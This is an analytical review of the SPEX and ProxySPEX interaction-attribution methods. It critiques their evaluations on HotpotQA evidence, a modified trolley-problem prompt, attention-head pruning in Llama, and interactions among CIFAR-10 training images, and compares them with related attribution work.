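The sum runs over the ten interactions. The comparison used third-order versions of Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap because no question needed more than three sentences. SPEX had the highest recovery rate at every number of queries. The poster gives its lead as 8.8% with 1,344 queries, 9.2% with 5,376 and 6.2% with 21,504. These figures are apparently percentage points over the next-best method. SPEX uses these query counts for 12 to 36 features, so the inputs were probably short.

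Under this formula, a method can score as well by finding one labelled sentence as by finding the whole combination. Suppose sentences 1, 2 and 3 are labelled. The set {1} scores 1, the same as {1, 2, 3}. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} scores only 0.75, less than {1}, even though it contains all the evidence and just one extra sentence.

Even an additive method could score reasonably well. If it listed ten single sentences and three of them were the labelled ones, it would score 30%. The poster's chart only goes up to 30%, so SPEX appears to score no higher than this. Kang and colleagues didn't include an additive method in the comparison, so we can't tell whether looking for interactions helped.

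They also give no score for random guessing. A random set of sentences has an expected score equal to the share of sentences that are labelled, whatever the size of the set. With three labelled sentences out of 20, that is 15%. If the model's output were simply an AND of the three labelled sentences, all seven non-empty subsets of them would have equally large Fourier coefficients, and a method that ranked those subsets first would score at least 70%. The actual scores are far lower, so either the model's output also depends on many unlabelled sentences or the methods rank the wrong sets highly.

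Other researchers have used stricter measures. On some tasks, *DeltaTrace* (2026), which scores individual tokens, measures what fraction of the labelled evidence appears among the top-ranked tokens. A method that found one of three equally long labelled sentences would score one third. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) checked whether a method finds the same interactions that people marked, separately from whether it finds the same words, and included a random baseline. A similar test for SPEX would count how often the labelled set itself is among the top interactions.

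In one case that Kang and colleagues show, with an input of 128 sentences, the most important third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. The question in the poster's example is on which day of the week a magazine comes out, and the magazine is identified only by its nomination of the actor George Rainsford for an award in 2017. One sentence links the actor to the TV Choice Awards, another describes *TV Choice* as a weekly magazine, and a third says that it goes on sale every Tuesday. There are 341,376 possible sets of three among 128 sentences, so this match is very unlikely to be luck. It demonstrates what SPEX is for much better than the average recovery rate does, but it is a single example that the developers chose to show, and they don't report how often the top third-order interaction matches the labels.

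### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

The human labels mark the sentences a reader needs, but the model may have used something else. If the model had learned in training that *TV Choice* comes out on Tuesdays, it could answer correctly without the sentence that says so. A correct explanation would then leave that sentence out and score lower for it. The labels are also relevant only when the model answers correctly, and Kang and colleagues don't report how many of Llama's answers were correct.

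Sun and colleagues found that the explanations that agree best with people are not always the most faithful to the model. They scored single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer phrases in BERT and BART, two older language models, on tasks that required comparing two pieces of text. The scores for both kinds of pairs agreed better with human labels than the single-token scores did, but the single-token scores were better at identifying words whose removal changed the model's prediction.

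That second result seems to contradict the removal tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX, but Sun and colleagues used different interaction methods and counted only changes in the predicted class, not changes in a continuous score. Still, the result shows that an explanation built from interactions doesn't necessarily identify more influential words than a simpler one.

### A trolley problem with an easy answer

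The best-known case study of SPEX uses an altered version of the trolley problem. In the usual dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one other person. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. The task is to judge whether it is true or false that you should not pull the lever. The right answer is clearly "True", but GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

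SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", and its scores suggested that the last sentence, about the muscle strain, helped the model answer correctly. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the original dilemma, since these words are typical of it.

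The team later tested this explanation by changing the prompt. In their 2026 overview, Butler and colleagues report that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is better evidence for the explanation than its plausibility, because the team used it to choose a change that worked. The edited prompts were also ordinary English, so the result doesn't depend on how the model reacts to placeholder tokens.

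But the result is harder to explain than it first appears. Butler and colleagues call the interaction a synergy. If the four words did harm only when they all appeared together, replacing both occurrences of "trolley" should have helped as much as replacing all four. Perhaps the model associates "tram" with the dilemma as strongly as "trolley". (Philippa Foot's original 1967 version was about a tram.) In that case, replacing only "pulling" and "lever" might have been enough.

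The words may instead be redundant cues, any one of which is enough for the model to associate the prompt with the original dilemma. That would explain why all four had to be removed. But if each cue alone did the full harm, the fourth-order interaction would be positive, and SPEX reported a negative one. The surrogate's other terms could complicate both accounts, and the failure rate can hide moderate effects. Starting from 92%, reducing the log-odds of a wrong answer by 1 lowers the failure rate only to 81%.

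Two more edits would help settle the question, one replacing only "pulling" and "lever" and the other replacing four other words. The overview mentions neither. It also leaves out how many times the team ran each prompt, which synonyms they used for "pulling" and "lever", and whether they also changed those words in the question.

### A second model and an image

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did about as badly on the altered trolley problem, with 11.8% correct over 1,000 runs, but apparently for different reasons. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence and found a strong interaction among the words "you haven't yet". Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. With 1,000 runs of each prompt, a nine-point gain would be far too large to be due to chance. The explanation again pointed to a change that helped, but the model still answered wrong almost four times out of five.

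In the image example, LLaVA-NeXT described a photograph as showing a dog playing with a basketball. Kang and colleagues divided the photograph into 48 patches and blurred different combinations of them. SHAP gave high scores to the dog and the ball separately. SPEX found positive interactions between them, so together they supported the description more than the sum of their separate effects. It also found negative interactions between different parts of the dog, which makes sense if any one part is enough to recognise the dog.

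Kang and colleagues conclude that the model understood that the dog and the ball were interacting, but this goes further than the evidence. The word "playing" fits the picture only if both are visible, so a positive interaction would also appear if the model had just learned that photographs of dogs with balls usually show play.

### Reading a list of interactions

A marginal explanation of a sentence can be shown by colouring its words, but ProxySPEX may return 200 overlapping sets of words, each with a positive or negative weight. Both papers say such lists are hard to read and call for better ways to display them. Some interactions also have no obvious meaning. In the trolley problem, for example, one of the strong interactions for Llama was between "trolley" and "A", the first word of the text.

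The signs are easy to misread too. A diagram on the SPEX poster describes a surrogate for "Her acting never fails to impress" with these weights:

| Words | Weight |
|---|---|
| never | −0.45 |
| fails | −0.61 |
| to | −0.01 |
| impress | +0.37 |
| never, fails | +0.70 |
| never, impress | −0.53 |
| never, fails, impress | +0.97 |

The weights are presumably AND terms, although the diagram labels this a Fourier surrogate. If they were Fourier coefficients, keeping "impress" would lower the average score by 0.74, the full sentence would score −0.10, and hiding every word would raise the score to +0.44. The weights make more sense as AND terms, with "impress" positive, "never" with "impress" negative, and the three words together strongly positive. A reader who treated them as Fourier coefficients would get the signs of the single words and of the triple backwards.

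Even specialists find interactions difficult. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) tested a tool that shows how several features of a table jointly affect a model's prediction. The five participants, all experienced in machine learning, rated the tool highly overall. But all five struggled with the view that separated a feature's own effect from its interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it. The study was small and didn't involve text, but its participants had more relevant training than most people who might use SPEX.

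Choosing larger features may make interactions easier to understand. Sun and colleagues found that interactions between phrases were easier to understand than interactions between single tokens, and that single-token scores were also fairly easy to understand. But they measured this by how strongly the scores were concentrated on a few items, not by asking people. If SPEX and ProxySPEX used sentences or paragraphs as features, people could at least read the interactions as text.

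### The TRUST assessment

Sanchez and Yu's TRUST framework grades interpretation methods on five tiers of evidence. They applied it to SPEX, which Yu helped develop.

| Tier | Main requirement | Grade for SPEX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model is accurate, and the explanation is faithful to it and useful for the task | Partial |
| 2 | Independent experts or established knowledge support the explanations | Partial |
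| 3 | Explanations are stable, and different readers understand them in the same way | Unaddressed |
| 4 | The method works on many datasets and where the right answer is known | Partial |
| 5 | Explanations lead to actions that later experiments confirm | Unaddressed |

Their main criticism is that researchers find complex interactions among words or phrases hard to interpret. They also note that the human labels in HotpotQA are a flat list, which doesn't match the structure of an interaction. They call it a list of words, but Kang and colleagues used labelled sentences. Experts have not yet reviewed the interactions interactively, and the tests cover only a few datasets.

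The third tier also covers whether an explanation stays the same under small changes. One could easily check this by running ProxySPEX twice on the same prompt with different random masks and comparing the top ten interactions, but neither paper reports such a test.

Sanchez and Yu also discuss iterative random forests, an earlier method that Yu helped develop and that inspired the framework. Researchers used a version of the method to look for genes that jointly affect a heart disease. Cardiovascular biologists reviewed the results without knowing which interactions the method had ranked highly and which were mid-ranked or random. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five effects the method had suggested. The method will naturally do well under a framework modelled on it, but the blinded review would be easy to copy. Researchers could show readers a model's answer with several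 groups of sentences, some from the top of the SPEX list and some chosen at random, and ask which group explains the answer.

Sanchez and Yu base their assessment of SPEX on HotpotQA and don't discuss the synonym test. That test comes closest to fifth-tier evidence for the method's explanations of prompts, because it used an explanation to choose an intervention and then measured the result. (ProxySPEX's pruning of attention heads is an intervention on the model itself.) But the test covers one prompt and one model, and the team that developed the method chose the example. A more convincing test would use a few dozen altered puzzles that a current model gets wrong. It would replace the words in each puzzle's top interaction and compare the results with replacing the same number of words chosen by SHAP or at random.

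## Interactions among attention heads and training examples

SPEX and ProxySPEX need only parts that one can switch off and a number to measure afterwards, so the features don't have to come from a prompt. Butler and colleagues also ran ProxySPEX on the attention heads inside a language model and on the training images of a classifier. The algorithm stays the same, but the computation needed for each query varies a lot. A query about attention heads means running the model on a set of exam questions with some heads switched off, while a query about training data means training a new model without some of the images.

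### Switching off attention heads

An attention head is a unit in a transformer that moves information from one position in the text to another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Butler and colleagues studied three groups of layers separately (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), so each experiment used 96 heads as features and left the other 928 unchanged.

The task was the 231-question high-school US history section of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and university subjects. The value function was the model's accuracy on the first 120 questions, and the other 111 served as the test set. Each layer group got 5,000 random masks (α ≈ 8), at about 1.7 seconds per query.

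To hide a head, the researchers set its output to zero. This shrinks the combined output of the layer, so they multiplied what remained by

(heads in the layer) / (heads kept in the layer)

If a mask keeps 16 of a layer's 32 heads, for example, their output is doubled.

They then used the integer program from the removal test to choose which heads to keep, this time maximizing predicted accuracy. One baseline was LASSO, fitted to the same 5,000 queries. The other, best-of-5,000, tried 5,000 random sets of heads of the required size and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the 120 training questions.

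Pruning with ProxySPEX gave the highest test accuracy for all three layer groups at all three pruning levels. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't list them in the text. Butler and colleagues write in their 2026 overview that pruning with ProxySPEX can also raise accuracy on this task above the intact model's.

LASSO used the same data, so its lower scores suggest that the interactions helped, but the test had only 111 questions. If two pruned models disagree on 20 of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 4 percentage points, so a lead of five questions would be only slightly larger than one standard error. All nine comparisons favor ProxySPEX, which strengthens the evidence, but they share one set of questions and come from only three ProxySPEX fits. Testing a second subject would be a much better check than adding a fourth pruning level.

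### Why later layers show more interactions

Butler and colleagues also divided each surrogate's variance among single heads, interactions within a layer, and interactions across layers. Single heads dominated in the early layers. The share of interactions grew with depth, mostly because of interactions within a layer. Only a third of the possible pairs among 96 heads are within a layer (1,488 of 4,560), so the number of possible pairs alone doesn't explain the concentration there.

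Some of it could come from the rescaling, however. Hiding one head increases the multiplier for every other head in its layer, which creates within-layer interactions even if the heads don't otherwise interact. This effect is probably small. If the rest of the model responded linearly to a layer's output, these interactions would account for only about 3% of the variance. Real models aren't linear, so the experiment would be worth repeating with a fixed multiplier of 2.

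Using accuracy as the value function can also create interactions. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits and two heads contribute 2 each. Hiding either head leaves a lead of 1, so the model still answers correctly, but hiding both puts the right answer 1 logit behind, so the model gets it wrong. The heads therefore interact in their effect on accuracy, even though their contributions to the logits just add up. The logit lead would be a better value function for studying how heads work together, and it can be computed from the same model runs.

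The result for the early layers may come from one or two heads that matter for many tasks. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026), zeroing a single head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered average accuracy on four general benchmarks, including MMLU, by 37.9 points. The model then gave every multiple-choice option an extremely low probability. Bair and colleagues found a few such "universal heads", all in the first two layers. If one or two of them account for most of the variance in layers 1–3, we can infer little from the large single-head share about whether the other heads there act independently, and nothing about history.

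### Interactions that appear only after damage

Zeroing a head gives the later layers an input they rarely or never received in training. A common alternative, activation patching, replaces the head's output with its output on a different text. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found that patching and zeroing had clearly different effects in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It also found that, in all three cases examined, the effect of zeroing two components in different layers together differed from the sum of their separate effects, and no rule predicted the sign of the difference.

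When some heads are removed, others can compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-known example in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads normally help to produce the right name, which has an original lead of 2.57 over the wrong one. Removing all three changes that lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

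This kind of interaction is real, but it describes the damaged model, because the backups do little while the main heads are working. Random masks damage the model, so a surrogate fitted to them will mix backup behaviour with the heads' normal roles. The surrogate can also miss backups entirely. If any one of eleven heads were enough to do the task, a random mask would remove all eleven only about once in 2,048 queries, or two or three times in 5,000.

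Gong and colleagues looked for backup heads directly. They measured the effect of removing each head, both with the three main heads present and with them absent, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. They then removed the main heads while fixing the selected heads' outputs at their values in the intact model. The lead fell sharply, which shows that the repair came from the change in those heads' outputs.

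ProxySPEX has no step like that. A large coefficient for two heads means that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. One head might use the other's output, both might supply the same information, or removing one might change the normalisation that later layers apply to the other's output. Distinguishing these possibilities requires further experiments inside the model.

Some researchers use the word "interaction" differently. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) applies the Möbius transform to attention heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama, but computes the terms from how predictable the heads' attention patterns are, singly and jointly. Two heads can therefore interact in this sense because their attention patterns are closely related, even if they don't affect the model's answer.

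### When an additive search is enough

Bair and colleagues also independently tested ProxySPEX on attention heads. Their own method fits a LASSO regression to random ablations, with each head switched off about equally often, and treats interactions as noise. They used each method to pick the five heads that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and then zeroed those heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

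| Method | Heads searched | Evaluations | Change on GSM8K | Change on simple arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | −41.9 | −61.2 |
| LASSO | 1,024 | 300 | −41.1 | −61.2 |
| LASSO | 1,024 | 100 | −34.1 | −46.1 |

The changes are in percentage points. LASSO did about as well with fewer evaluations, although it searched the whole model and ProxySPEX searched only layers 14 to 16. Going by the layer numbers, that range contains the two heads that matter most, which made ProxySPEX's search much easier. But ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the evaluation budget that its developers used for 96 heads. Small differences in the table mean little, since elsewhere in the same paper the LASSO method averaged a drop of 52.4 points on GSM8K with 300 evaluations.

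This doesn't contradict the pruning study. Two heads alone account for a 35-point drop on GSM8K, and a method can find two heads with large separate effects without modeling interactions. But pruning dozens of heads while preserving accuracy depends on predicting what happens when they are all missing together. For finding only a few essential heads, LASSO looks like the better use of the queries.

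### Training images as features

The second case study uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. A mask now selects which images go into the training set. For a given test image, the value function is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class, so it is positive when the trained model classifies the image correctly.

Butler and colleagues reused the 300,000 existing training runs, which gave α ≈ 0.38. Reaching α = 2 would have taken about 1.6 million runs. Every trained model can classify every test image, so the same runs can be used to explain any number of predictions, whereas each new prompt needs its own queries. They fitted ProxySPEX to 60 test images, six from each class.

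They were looking for two kinds of interaction. In a synergistic interaction, training images together shape a decision boundary that none of them could shape alone. In a redundant one, the images carry similar information, so their joint influence is smaller than the sum of their separate influences. To find them, Butler and colleagues converted the spectrum to AND terms and went by the sign of the weight:

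| Images in the set | Synergistic | Redundant |
|---|---|---|
| All from the test image's class | positive | negative |
| At least one from another class | negative | positive |

For each kind and set size, they reported the set with the largest weight. The signs differ between rows because images of the right class usually raise the value function and images of other classes usually lower it.

They call the definition a heuristic that doesn't perfectly isolate synergy. For one test image of a frog, the top "synergistic" pair includes redundant images of birds. They attribute this to strong higher-order interactions involving those birds.

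The definition has other problems. The second row includes mixed sets, such as one frog and one bird for a frog test image. The frog should raise the value and the bird should lower it, so neither sign has an obvious meaning. The rule can also mislabel redundancy as synergy in sets of three, the size of the examples in the paper's main text. Suppose any one of three near-identical frog images raises the value by 1, and further copies add nothing. The AND terms are then +1 for each image, −1 for each pair and +1 for all three. The rule correctly labels the pairs redundant but labels the triple synergistic.

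AND terms are also a strange choice for this data. A pair's weight describes how two images interact when the training set contains no other images, but every model in the data was trained on about 25,000. The Banzhaf interaction index averages over training sets of roughly that size, so it would be much closer to what was measured in the runs.

### What the pictures show

The results are mostly example images. In their overview, Butler and colleagues describe a test image of an automobile that shares a trait with each of its synergistic training images, which are a low sports car, a boxy yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle with a horizontal stripe. For a test image of a horse, the redundant training images are several dogs with similar silhouettes.

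These examples are plausible, but people easily find resemblances between pictures. Butler and colleagues didn't compare the examples with randomly chosen sets, report R² for these surrogates, or retrain a model without the images in question. These checks matter because 50,000 images form 1.25 billion pairs, and the strongest chance correlation between any of those pairs and 300,000 results would appear to explain about 0.013% of the variance. That is more than the 0.002% each image would account for if single images shared all the variance equally. ProxySPEX doesn't test every pair, which lowers the risk of picking up a chance correlation, but a reported pair could still be a coincidence.

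Retraining the model with both images, with each one alone, and with neither would be a direct test. Each version would need many runs because models trained on the same data also differ by chance.

### Newer surrogates for training data

Several research teams have since measured interactions among training data. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a small transformer must combine three relations, such as "add 4", "add 7" and "add 3". They divided the training data into 24 groups. Groups that taught the same relation could replace one another, while groups that taught different relations were needed together. The researchers trained a new model on each of up to 1,024 subsets and tried to predict the results for other subsets.

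| Surrogate | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| With pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 |
| With pairs and triples | 0.510 | 0.342 |
| Kernel regression | 0.386 | 0.257 |
| Tensor network (sum of products) | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| Tensor network (chain) | 0.188 | 0.071 |

The errors are normalised squared errors. Doubling the data hardly helps the additive surrogate, the same plateau that LASSO reaches on text. The sum-of-products version has the form

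f̂(m) = Σ_r Π_i (a_ri + b_ri · m_i)

where each product r has two numbers for every feature i. An AND of ten features is a single product in this form, so the large interactions that defeat SPEX and ProxySPEX needn't make the surrogate complicated.

Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model, on subsets of facts about sports and music. R² rose from 0.58 for the additive surrogate to 0.67 for a single tensor network, while adding only pairwise interactions didn't help (0.57). The task was built to contain strong interactions, so a large gain was to be expected. On a news classification task, simpler surrogates did better at some budgets. The comparisons don't include ProxySPEX.

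*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) uses kernel regression, which predicts the result for a subset from the results for similar subsets. On CIFAR-10, its residual error was 1.0, compared with 4.4 for an additive surrogate. *GRASP* (2026) reports that, for language model pretraining data, adding interactions raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.086 to 0.360. Both results make an additive model of training data hard to defend as a general rule, though neither shows that a particular interaction is correct.

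### Avoiding the training runs

Existing runs like those for CIFAR-10 are rare, and new ones are expensive. One alternative is to calculate the effects from the model's gradients. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to estimate the results of training on different subsets, with an average error between 0.4% and 2.4% across four tasks. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) derives a formula for the interaction between two training examples from a second-order expansion of the target function.

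In *SurrogateSHAP*, Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) kept the boosted trees but made the queries faster. They wanted to credit the people or organisations whose pictures had trained an image generator. Retraining their smallest generator on one subset of contributors took 234 minutes, so the 600 subsets they used would have taken almost 98 days. Instead, they left the trained generator unchanged and sampled images only for prompts belonging to the contributors in each subset. This took 11 minutes per subset, or about four and a half days in total.

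The shortcut assumes that removing one contributor barely changes how the generator draws everyone else's subjects. It therefore leaves out interactions that arise during training, such as one artist's pictures improving the model's imitation of another artist's work. The remaining interactions come from scoring a collection of images as a whole, where a contributor adds less variety if someone else has already supplied similar pictures.

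Lu and colleagues read Shapley values directly from the trees because they think ProxySPEX's truncation can lose higher-order effects. On artificial functions with ten players and interactions among up to three of them, their estimates were more accurate than ProxySPEX's. Their method gives one score per player and does not list interactions.

The team did test an explanation by retraining, however. A generator of skin images had learned a false link between a patient's sex and melanoma, with a correlation of 0.21 in the images it produced. According to the scores, images from one of ten hospitals were the main source of the link. After the team retrained the generator without those images, the correlation fell to almost zero.
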